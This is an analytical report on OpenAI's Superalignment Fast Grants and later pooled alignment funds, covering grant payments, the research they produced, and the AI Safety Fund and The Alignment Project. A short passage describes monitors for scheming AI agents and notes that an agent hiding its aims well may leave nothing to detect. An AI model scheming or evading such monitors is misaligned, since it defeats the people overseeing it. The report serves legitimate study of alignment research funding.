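The University of Virginia announced Yu Meng's award in September 2024, four months after OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI evidently did not cancel that grant, though the money may have arrived in the spring. It probably did not cancel Li and Arora's grant either, since the nonprofit paid both of their institutions in 2024.

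Money that the nonprofit owed for later years should begin to appear in its return for 2025. The nonprofit gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants went to more than 200 recipients, according to 凤凰网's report on the return, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But nearly all of this money went to American community groups rather than to what the nonprofit already owed. It announced $40.5 million for 208 such groups in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

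If the $41 million total is rounded to the nearest million, the true figure is between $40.5 million and $41.5 million. That leaves at most about $1 million for everything else the nonprofit funded in 2025.

| Year | All grants by the nonprofit | Superalignment grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.64 million | None |
| 2024 | $7.61 million | $4.927 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Probably less than $1 million |

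The 2025 estimate assumes that the nonprofit recorded the whole $40.5 million in that year's accounts. It announced the awards only four weeks before the year ended, so it may have recorded some of them in 2026, in which case other grants could make up more of the 2025 total. The full list of grants in the 2025 return should settle this, because it should name any American university that received more than $5,000.

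Unless much of the community money did move into 2026, the nonprofit did not pay the missing $5.07 million in 2025. There are several places where it could be:

- **Schmidt's own giving.** An equal split, in which he and OpenAI each paid recipients separately, requires the fewest coincidences, but no public document confirms it.
- **OpenAI's business.** The company could have paid the students, independent researchers and foreign groups that are missing from the nonprofit's 2024 return.
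- **Later years.** The nonprofit may have entered some grants in 2026. Its return for that year is unlikely to be public before late 2027.
- **Nowhere.** OpenAI may have found fewer good projects than it expected, or some winners may have failed the final checks or turned the money down.

Only the last of these would mean that OpenAI fell short of its $10 million commitment, and even then it might not have broken a promise to any recipient. A researcher who had signed an agreement and never received the money would have had good reason to complain, as would the university. No such complaint seems to have surfaced, which is mild evidence that OpenAI paid the people it had promised to pay. The evidence would be stronger if more recipients' names were public, since journalists could then ask them.

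### Later installments

If OpenAI paid a grant in yearly installments from April 2024, the first progress review would have come around April 2025, eleven months after it dissolved the Superalignment team.

Some recipients were due no later installments. Virginia's $200,000 was Meng's whole award, and it all appeared in one year. The $150,000 payments to Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania were probably full student fellowships. If so, OpenAI sent all of the money through the universities and paid none of it directly to the students.

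The larger payments are more ambiguous. Berkeley's $950,000 could have been several complete grants or the first year of one or two very large ones. If it was a first-year payment, Berkeley would have expected a similar sum in 2025, which alone would have filled nearly all the room in the nonprofit's accounts for that year. Complete grants are therefore more likely, at least if the nonprofit kept its commitments.

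OpenAI could have planned further payments to Berkeley even though the line for grants payable in its 2024 accounts is blank. A charity may not have to record a future installment as a debt if it can still refuse to pay, for example after an unsatisfactory review.

Berkeley, Michigan, Virginia and the University of Texas at Austin, which together received about a third of the money in the 2024 return, are public universities subject to state open-records laws. Their gift letters and bank records would show when OpenAI's money arrived, whether it was due in installments, and which researchers it was for. Some states let universities keep donors' records private, but a request to all four would have a good chance of producing some records.

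### Reports, Slack and office hours

Grantees were supposed to send OpenAI a short email every quarter. For a grant that started in April 2024, the first email would have been due in July, about two months after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. The team probably never received a full round of these emails, and it is not known who did.

The nonprofit had almost no staff to read reports from grantees. Its entire payroll for 2024 was $14,076, most of it for a small share of the working time of its treasurer and secretary, Chris Clark. The tax return also does not show that the nonprofit required any reports. OpenAI wrote that it monitors grants by methods that may include a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the recipient and the type and size of the grant.

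OpenAI's later reorganizations make it even harder to guess who was responsible for the grants. The Next Web describes a team called Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months, so it must have started around October 2024, when the grants were already half a year old. OpenAI dissolved another safety team, AGI Readiness, that same month after its leader, Miles Brundage, left. No public document connects either team to the grants. A two-year award that ran from April 2024 to April 2026 would have outlasted all three teams. Someone elsewhere in the company, perhaps in research management or finance, may have collected the grantees' reports throughout.

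It is hard to tell from public evidence whether OpenAI ever started the Slack workspace and office hours it had planned, or how long they ran, because they would have left no public record.

By late August 2024, though, many of the people grantees might have hoped to meet at OpenAI had left. They included both leaders of the team, the researcher who did most to launch the program, the one who had presented its main research agenda, and the co-founder who took over part of the team's work. Fortune names six more safety researchers who had resigned. OpenAI still employed other people who worked on alignment, and they may have made time for grantees. But a newcomer who had applied for a grant hoping to learn from Leike or Burns could no longer do so through OpenAI.

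This probably mattered less to established professors than to students, especially doctoral students whose departments had nobody working on alignment. Arora, for example, didn't need OpenAI's help to plan a theory project or find colleagues to discuss it with.

### Renewal and a second round

OpenAI had said only that it hoped to continue the one-year student fellowship, so it broke no commitment if it let the program end.

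It is unknown whether OpenAI renewed any fellowships. Students who started in the middle of 2024 would have needed an answer about renewal by the middle of 2025. The $1 million or so left in the nonprofit's 2025 total could have paid for about six fellowships at $150,000 each, but only if it funded nothing else. The company could have paid for more. OpenAI could also have extended a few students' funding without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it renewed none.

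A second class of students is less likely, because OpenAI would have had to invite applications. OpenAI called the Safety Fellowship it announced in April 2026 a pilot, which suggests that it did not see the program as a continuation of the earlier one.

OpenAI does not seem to have promised a second round of the main grants, and there is no sign that it held one. It had turned down about 2,650 people in the first round, so it had no shortage of applicants. It also had the forms, the terms and a sample agreement, and could have reopened the program with little extra work. Most likely it didn't because the people who wanted the program had left. OpenAI was also putting its effort into testing current models, which gave it less reason to pay for theories about future ones.

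After the Fast Grants in December 2023, OpenAI announced no new program for outside safety research until October 2025, when its nonprofit promised money for AI resilience. It next announced money specifically for alignment in February 2026, through The Alignment Project. Researchers who had moved into alignment on a one-year grant would have run out of OpenAI's money in 2025, and most would have needed another funder to stay in the field.

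## What the Superalignment grantees published

At least three publications credit OpenAI's Superalignment grants by name: a theory of weak-to-strong generalization, experiments on problems harder than those people had supervised, and a survey of open problems in AI governance.

OpenAI funded 50 applicants, so the full number of papers from the program is almost certainly much higher than the three confirmed here. Other papers, including ones on interpretability and robustness, may also credit the program, and some grantees may have thanked OpenAI without naming the program. The three confirmed papers show the kind of research some of the money supported, but they can't be used to judge how productive the program was.

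### How researchers measure weak-to-strong generalization

The first publication proposes an explanation for why GPT-4 outperformed the GPT-2-level model whose answers it had learned from in OpenAI's December 2023 experiment. Researchers call the weak model the teacher and the strong one the student.

OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect this. They argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code should already know whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to get the student to use what it knows, not teach it a new skill, and flawed labels may be enough for that.

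The eventual aim was for people to be the teacher. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by the researchers, gives the example of questions too difficult for people to answer. The researchers would train a model to tell the truth on questions people can answer, and hope that it applied the same idea of truth to the difficult ones.

To measure how well this works, researchers compare three scores on the same test:

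- The **weak score** is the teacher's own.
- The **weak-to-strong score** is the student's after training on the teacher's labels.
- The **strong ceiling** is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

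Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 70%, and the strong model 80% when trained on correct labels. The PGR is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the strong model trained on correct labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

PGR is unreliable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. If they score 78% and 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. Researchers also need correct labels to find the ceiling, so they can calculate PGR only for tasks that people can already judge.

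### Why a student can beat its teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in networks simple enough to prove theorems about. Li and Arora are among the six authors, and the paper acknowledges their Superalignment grant. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

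Each network has two layers. The first calculates a number of features of the input, using random weights that never change. The second adds these features together, and training adjusts only the weights in this sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\sigma(\langle u_i, x\rangle)$$

Here x is the input, m is the number of features, the u's are the fixed random weights, σ is a simple fixed function, and the w's are the weights that training adjusts. The teacher and the student differ only in m. The teacher has few features, but it is trained on unlimited correct examples, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has far more features and is trained only on the teacher's labels.

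One might expect the student to copy the teacher's errors along with everything else. It does in the end, but it learns some things much sooner than others. The teacher's labels can be split into separate patterns, and after training for a time t the student has learned this share of each one:

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

The number ψ is larger for patterns that the student's features represent strongly. If ψ is 1 for the true function and 0.01 for the teacher's errors, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the part of the true function that is in the labels and only 4.9% of the errors. If training stops there, the student is better than its teacher. By t = 500 it has learned 99.3% of the errors too, and the advantage is almost gone. The improvement therefore depends on early stopping, the common technique of ending training before a model fully fits its data.

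OpenAI's researchers gave a different explanation, that the teacher's labels brought out knowledge GPT-4 already had from its earlier training. The student that Medvedev and colleagues studied starts from nothing, so their result shows that larger size alone can be enough. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, since GPT-4 could benefit from both its size and its earlier training. But a student's success doesn't prove that it had hidden knowledge.

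### The limit on improvement

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the student can outperform the teacher. They measured error as the average squared difference from the true function, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is L, the student's error can't fall below roughly L², no matter when training stops.

Suppose, for example, that the true function is a single pattern and the teacher's error is 0.1. If the teacher has learned as well as its features allow, its labels contain the true function at 90% of its proper strength. The missing 10% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the teacher's error, and the other 0.09 comes from stray patterns in the labels. By stopping training early, the student can avoid nearly all of the stray patterns, but it can't restore the missing 10%, because nothing in the labels shows that it is missing. The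 student's error is therefore at least 0.01.

Now suppose that the student would have almost no error if it learned from correct labels. The best possible PGR is then

$$\frac{L - L^2}{L - 0} = 1 - L.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 allows a PGR of at most 0.9, and one with an error of 0.5 allows at most 0.5. With a worse teacher, there is therefore more error to correct, and the student can correct a smaller share of it.

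These numbers don't apply to language models. GPT-4 was choosing answers to questions, which researchers score by the percentage right, and it did not start from zero. The general lesson is more likely to apply: a student can discard errors that look different from the truth, but it cannot detect what its teacher consistently leaves out.

Early stopping was already standard, so the paper's contribution is an explanation of why the technique works here. The paper doesn't offer the new algorithms that Li and Arora had also hoped to design.

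### What later theory confirmed

The limit has held up, and later work showed that students can reach it. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied the same two-step training with different mathematics and funding from other sources. In their main result, the input consists of d numbers, the true function is a single pattern of complexity k, and the teacher has d<sup>α</sup> features. If α is larger than k and training stops at the right time, then apart from constant factors

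$$L_{\text{teacher}} \approx d^{-(\alpha-k)}, \qquad L_{\text{student}} \approx d^{-2(\alpha-k)}.$$

For example, with d = 100, k = 2 and α = 3, the teacher has a million features and an error of about 1 in 100, while the student's error is about 1 in 10,000.

For the type of network Medvedev and colleagues studied, this result depends on the assumption that Oliveira and Paquette's simplified formulas accurately describe the real networks. They did not prove this assumption, but in their simulations the formulas closely matched the networks.

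The same analysis shows when the improvement shrinks or disappears. If α is no larger than k, the teacher is too small to learn the pattern, and a bigger student doesn't help. The student also has to stop training at the right time, because it learns nothing useful if it stops too soon and becomes a copy of its teacher if it never stops. When a function is made of several patterns, each has its own best stopping time, and training long enough to learn the most complex one may add avoidable errors on the simpler ones. The student can still improve a lot if its teacher can learn every pattern, but it may no longer reach the limit.

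*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) studies similar networks and is also encouraging about the size of the effect. It shows that learning from a weak teacher can improve the scaling law for the student's error, so that the error falls faster as training is scaled up.

### When the effect fails

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines when a student can outperform its teacher if both are trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from fitting noise. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the student could outperform it by compensating for that. If the teacher's penalty was already the best one, a student could still do better if its features suited the task, but one with poor features never did, whatever penalty it used.

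A student can sometimes succeed despite very poor labels. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* considers classification tasks in which the teacher's labels become almost indistinguishable from random guesses. As the problem grows, the student either generalizes successfully or ends up guessing as well. A team that saw only the teacher's labels might struggle to predict which will happen.

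The choice of training examples also matters. Oliveira and Paquette cite research that attributes the effect to examples containing both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student, which can also detect the hard pattern, learns to connect it with the right answer. The student can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern, where the teacher could only guess.

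Tests on language models support this account. An 8-billion-parameter student learned from a half-billion-parameter teacher on 19 datasets. The student generally improved more when a larger share of its examples contained both patterns, and weak-to-strong training worked badly when too few did.

The worry Burns raised in 2023 still applies: a superhuman model may be very good at imitating people, including their mistakes. Early stopping works in the simple networks because the student is slow to learn its teacher's errors. A language model trained on billions of human sentences may already be able to predict how people tend to go wrong. It could then learn their errors as quickly as the truth, and stopping training early would not keep the errors out.

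### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

People can often judge easy tasks reliably even if they can't judge hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore gave their models good supervision on easy problems and none on hard ones. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the strong model received unreliable labels. The acknowledgments in the conference version name the Superalignment Fast Grants.

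They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy, and the models could learn from full solutions to them. Levels 4 and 5 counted as hard, and the models saw only the questions. The method depends on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, on solutions to easy problems. This model was the generator.
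2. They trained an evaluator on easy problems too. It learned to predict whether each step of a solution was correct.
3. They had the generator write many solutions to each test problem, including hard ones, and used the evaluator's scores to choose an answer.
4. In separate experiments, they trained the generator further by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's scores as part of the reward.

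Using the evaluator to choose among solutions worked well. Each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's rating. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. Plain majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% with a generator of that size trained on easy problems. The comparison isn't exact, because the weighted vote used four times as many solutions. But a sixteenfold increase, from 16 to 256, had added only 5.2 points to that majority vote, so the evaluator probably accounts for much of the difference.

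The evaluator beat majority voting by more on harder problems, where people would most need help supervising stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the answers of a 34-billion-parameter generator, so the evaluator did not have to be as large as the model it judged.

The reinforcement learning results are less convincing than they first appear. The table gives the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem.

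| How the model was trained | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| On solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| On solutions to problems at every level | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct answers at every level | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the easy-problem evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The last row has the best overall score, beating the previous reinforcement learning record of 33.0%, which was set with supervision at every level. Sun and colleagues emphasized that a model with human supervision only on easy problems had done better than models with more supervision. This was partly why they chose not to report a figure like PGR. When a student beats its supposed ceiling, its PGR is above 1 and the ceiling is no longer a useful standard.

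But most of the improvement came on easy problems. Reinforcement learning with the evaluator raised the score on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of about three problems out of roughly 260. A score of 15% on that many problems has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences in the hard column. The experiment is good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can help select answers to hard ones, but weak evidence that it can train a model to solve hard problems by itself.

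Sun and colleagues also tested the selection method on programming. They trained the evaluator on introductory tasks and had it choose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. Compared with the model's single most likely program, this raised the share of fully correct programs from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview questions and from 1.0% to 3.0% on competition problems. The interview result is more informative because it covers 300 questions, while the competition result is a change from one solved problem to three out of 100.

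All these models are far behind current ones, so the scores no longer matter much. A more lasting limitation is that the hard problems weren't much harder than the easy ones. Llemma had also trained on mathematical writing before the experiment, and may already have seen material at the harder levels. Someone supervising a superhuman system would need the evaluator to stay accurate across a much larger gap, and would have no answer key to check whether it still worked.

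### New ideas and new people

The third publication, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), is a long survey of technical research questions that matter for governing AI. In the acknowledgments, a contributor identified by the initials RS thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant and Stanford Data Science for other support. Several coauthors list their own funders, including Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation. The grant may therefore have paid for some of RS's time on the survey, but there is no reason to think OpenAI commissioned it.

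Of the three, only the survey falls outside the subjects OpenAI listed in its call. Medvedev and colleagues worked on the first subject on the list. Sun and colleagues worked on scalable oversight and, in part of their study, used PRM800K, OpenAI's published set of step-by-step judgments of mathematical solutions. Both papers contain original ideas, but they belong to lines of research OpenAI had already begun. If most of the other grantees' work was similar, the program sped up OpenAI's agenda more than it widened it.

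The two papers also suggest different things about recruitment. Within a year of the award, Li had moved from the general theory of deep learning to proving a theorem about a problem in alignment. In Sun's case, the grant supported people who were already in the field. He had published two papers in 2023 on getting language models to align themselves with little human supervision, and three of his coauthors on *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* had worked on them too.

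The work by Li, Arora and their coauthors had its clearest influence on Oliveira and Paquette's paper. Oliveira and Paquette built directly on its setup, and they thank Nathan Srebro, one of Li and Arora's coauthors, for explaining the problem and suggesting the topic. Canadian research agencies, Google and the US Air Force supported them, so OpenAI's grant to two researchers also contributed to work that OpenAI wasn't funding.

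This is one clear case of influence on theory. It would matter more for safety if a developer had used these results to train or supervise a real model, but the two papers' connections to the grant program don't show that anyone did. Citation counts wouldn't show this either, because researchers may cite a theorem for its mathematics without working on alignment.

Fellows' later careers would be the best evidence of whether the fellowships brought people into alignment research. A student who finished a fellowship in 2025 and still works on alignment at the end of 2026 is a better sign than a single paper. But without the fellows' names, outsiders can't follow the whole group and would mostly find the people who stayed, because someone who left for another field has less reason to mention the fellowship.

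### Why the effect of a grant is hard to isolate

A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Acknowledgments can establish only the first of these.

The first version of *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* appeared in March 2024. Li and Arora received their award in April, and OpenAI was aiming to pay grantees by the middle of that month, so much of the work on mathematics was probably complete before the money arrived. The grant is more likely to have funded the programming experiments, which an early version of the paper doesn't include. It may also have paid for revisions, or for later projects that don't mention the grant.

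Li and Arora's paper came out in March 2025, eleven months after their award, so the timing fits much better. But four of its six authors were not named on the award. Li and Arora had permanent research positions and might have studied the subject anyway, perhaps later or with less help from students.

Other funders also make it harder to judge what OpenAI's grants achieved. Besides OpenAI, Sun and colleagues thank a Microsoft program that gives researchers access to AI models, and individual authors thank Google, the National Science Foundation and the nonprofit Convergent Research. If each funder claimed the whole paper, it would be counted several times. Dividing the credit by the size of each contribution wouldn't show how much each one mattered, because a small sum at the right moment can matter more than a large one that replaces money a laboratory already had.

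Besides the grants, OpenAI encouraged research by releasing its weak-to-strong results and code for similar experiments to everyone, including the applicants it turned down. An interesting problem and free code may have brought more people to the subject than the grants did. Oliveira and Paquette discuss about a dozen other theoretical papers on weak-to-strong generalization and closely related training. At least some of this research didn't need OpenAI's money, since the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported the work on examples with both easy and hard patterns.

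OpenAI presumably chose the applicants it thought most likely to do good research. Such people tend to publish good papers with or without a particular grant, so their success can make the program look effective even if it had no effect. Comparing them with the average applicant would exaggerate what the money achieved.

A fairer comparison would use applicants who narrowly missed out. If OpenAI kept its reviewers' scores, it could take the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked rejected applicants, who should have been about equally promising, and count how many in each group were publishing on alignment two years later. Only OpenAI could easily do this, since it has the applications.

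Even that might not give a clear answer, because the program was small. Suppose that 25 people just above the line were compared with 25 just below it, and that 50% of the first group and 30% of the second were still working on alignment. The 20-point difference would make the program look like a success, but its standard error would be about 14 points, so it could easily arise by chance. Some of the second group would probably also have found money elsewhere, so the comparison would understate how useful grants are in general.

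## Paying into shared funds: the AI Safety Fund and The Alignment Project

OpenAI next announced money specifically for alignment research in February 2026, when it promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It left the choice of projects to others, an approach it had first taken in October 2023 with the AI Safety Fund.

### How a donor can influence a pooled fund

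In a pooled fund, an administrator rather than the donor usually writes the call for applications, chooses the grantees and signs their agreements. Researchers may never learn whose money paid for their work. This separation matters most for research that could embarrass a donor, such as a test showing that one of its models is dangerous.

Donors still have some influence. They can help define a fund's subject before it opens, and some funds let them score applications. They can also reserve their money for certain recipients. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, offered The Alignment Project up to $1 million (presumably in Canadian dollars) for research in Canada. Any donor can also decline to give again, so an administrator that hopes for more money has a reason to avoid grants that would upset its donors.

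### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The launch announcement, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), gives only the combined total, and the Forum's later pages on the fund don't break it down by donor either.

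The best evidence of OpenAI's share is its nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which lists a $1 million grant to the fund. That is just under a tenth of the total, and a little less than the $1.25 million each of the eight donors would have given in an equal split of $10 million. OpenAI's business may have given more without leaving a public record.

The Meridian Institute, which was separate from the donors, initially ran the AI Safety Fund through Meridian Prime. The fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on AI agents, said that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not disqualify applicants from a grant. Applicants also had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

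In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An association of AI companies now manages the money for independent tests of its members' models. The Forum may have kept Meridian's rules, but it is much less independent of the donors than Meridian was.

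The fund has held two rounds. In April 2024 it gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, to develop new ways to evaluate what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would name these recipients in July and publish their research results on its website.

The second round was open to anyone eligible. In November and December 2024, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It received more than 100 proposals and gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 each. The agent call limited projects to $500,000 and one year. The Frontier Model Forum published its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* on 11 December 2025, more than ten months after the agent call closed. Some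 recipients may have heard much earlier, and it isn't clear how many of the 11 Meridian had chosen before it shut down.

The agent call covered some of the same questions as OpenAI's own agent grants, including how to verify an agent's identity, and listed OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents as relevant reading. The paper was an obvious choice, so its inclusion is no sign that OpenAI interfered, but a company that publishes early on a subject can influence what a fund pays for without asking.

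### Two projects from the second round

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received a grant to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. An agent is scheming if it appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want. A black box monitor uses only what the agent writes and does, not the calculations inside the model, so people outside the company that made the agent can use one. Its main weakness is that an agent that hides its aims well may leave nothing suspicious to detect.

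Morgan State University, in Baltimore, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Testing a model by itself can't show how much it helps people. For example, a model might find 12 of 20 flaws in a program alone, while skilled people find 11 without it and 13 with it. The model would then be helping them find only two more flaws.

The Forum has published these projects' titles but reports no findings in its announcement or on the fund's main page. One-year projects that began in 2025 should have ended by now, so any results should appear soon if the fund's 2024 promise to publish also applies to the second round.

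The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems in AI safety and security, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. *AI Safety Fund* doesn't give the amount left, but it is probably less than half of the roughly $10 million total, since the first round had to come out of the same money.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched The Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. If Schmidt did pay half of the Fast Grants, OpenAI gave more to The Alignment Project than to that program.

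The fund offers £50,000 to £1 million per project for work on two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe how the selection was to work, and AISI later published the numbers:

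1. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. AISI received more than 800 of these from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. After checking eligibility, AISI's researchers assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They shortlisted 101.
3. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its plan and budget with a "research sponsor" from AISI.
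4. A panel of experts reviewed the full applications. It excluded the sponsors, who might have favored proposals they had helped to write.
5. A selection board made the final decisions. It funded 60 projects in eight countries.

This process largely avoids the problem that critics and defenders of the Fast Grants application form had argued about. AISI asked for detailed plans only from shortlisted teams, and about 59% of them got a grant. The 700 or so teams that AISI turned down earlier lost much less time.

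### Whether OpenAI affected the choice

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the existing selection process. Applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its gift, and AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped the call or the shortlist as a donor.

The fund's rules are less strict than OpenAI's statement. They let each donor review and score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI could have a larger role in a future round without a rule change.

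OpenAI also had an indirect connection to the fund through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. Kolter is one of the expert advisers who guide the fund's general direction. Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants, is also an adviser. AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account in reviewing applications, and there is no evidence that either man influenced an award. The field is so small that expert advisers without such connections are hard to find.

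### What OpenAI's money added

OpenAI's gift was for the first round. OpenAI wrote that it would increase the number of already vetted projects that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could fund in "the current round". In *The Alignment Project*, a later version of the fund's website, AISI reported awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in that round. That total covers the whole fund, so it should include OpenAI's share.

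The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. Nobody has said which 12, and because the money was pooled, there may be no specific 12. The gift let AISI fund projects it would otherwise have had to turn down. AISI would have funded the strongest projects anyway, so it would be misleading to credit OpenAI with a fifth of every project. The added projects were probably near the bottom of the 60, though they may have been almost as good as the ones just above them.

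The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects. One, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimizer will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimizer whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether developers could use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

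LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little like an agent as possible, to reduce the risk that it will develop aims of its own. The system also tracks the source and trustworthiness of its information, which should help it tell facts from opinions.

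The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale University and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the third project, on the rules and incentives around AI systems. They are studying, for example, what happens when a developer can decide what a system remembers. Unlike an employer with an employee, a developer can make an AI system forget a conversation, which may allow safeguards that would be impossible with people.

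None of these three projects is an obvious extension of OpenAI's own research, unlike the two technical papers known to have come out of the Fast Grants. AISI chose the three to show the range of its projects, so the other 57 may be more conventional. Still, the three are the kind of work OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to do.

It is too early to judge the results. The fund recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so even a six-month project that began in March 2026 would not have ended until September. AISI does not appear to have published a summary of findings. Much of the money has probably not reached researchers yet, because AISI normally pays monthly for work already done. A two-year project that began in March would have received less than half of its grant by December.

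### The missing second round

In February 2026 AISI said that it would open a second round that summer, and the UK government said the same in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later wrote on its website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The second round seems not to have taken place.

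AISI gave no reason there. It may have run out of money, since it had awarded the whole £27 million in the first round. It had also lost some of the people who ran the fund. In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment research group, founded a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). It is now called Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and would continue to advise it.

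Much the same thing had happened to the Fast Grants when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. AISI's grantees are better off because their formal funding agreements don't depend on particular employees. But their research sponsors are harder to replace. AISI had told applicants to expect monthly calls with a sponsor, and the departures left it with fewer people who could be sponsors.

*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant of $108 million to Resolution, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. The total is more than four times the value of The Alignment Project, which Resolution's founders used to run. Resolution will spend most of the money on its own research, but it has set aside a small budget for grants to others.

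### Shared funds and OpenAI's own programs

The table compares the two pooled funds with three programs that OpenAI ran itself.

| Program | Applicants funded | Acceptance rate | Recipients named | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-input grants | 10 of nearly 1,000 | About 1% | All | Public report from each team |
| Cybersecurity grants, to March 2025 | 28 of more than 1,000 | Below 2.8% | Eight | No final report required |
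| Superalignment Fast Grants | 50 of 2,700 | 1.9% | No list found | Quarterly emails and a write-up |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 11 of more than 100 | Below 11% | All | Fund promised in 2024 to publish results |
| The Alignment Project, first round | 60 of more than 800 | Below 7.5% | All | Milestone reports and a final report to AISI |

The pooled funds' higher acceptance rates don't mean that their standards were lower, because the Fast Grants probably attracted many more weak applications by welcoming students, individuals and newcomers. The Alignment Project, by contrast, required lead applicants to have an employment contract with an eligible organization, although it tried to find hosts for independent researchers.

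The pooled funds have been more open about their recipients than OpenAI was in its two larger programs. Anyone can look up the 60 teams in The Alignment Project and check what they publish. But a company can be just as open when it runs its own program, as OpenAI was with its public-input grants. OpenAI also required each of those teams to publish a report, whereas AISI's grantees send their final reports to AISI.

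### The case for shared funds

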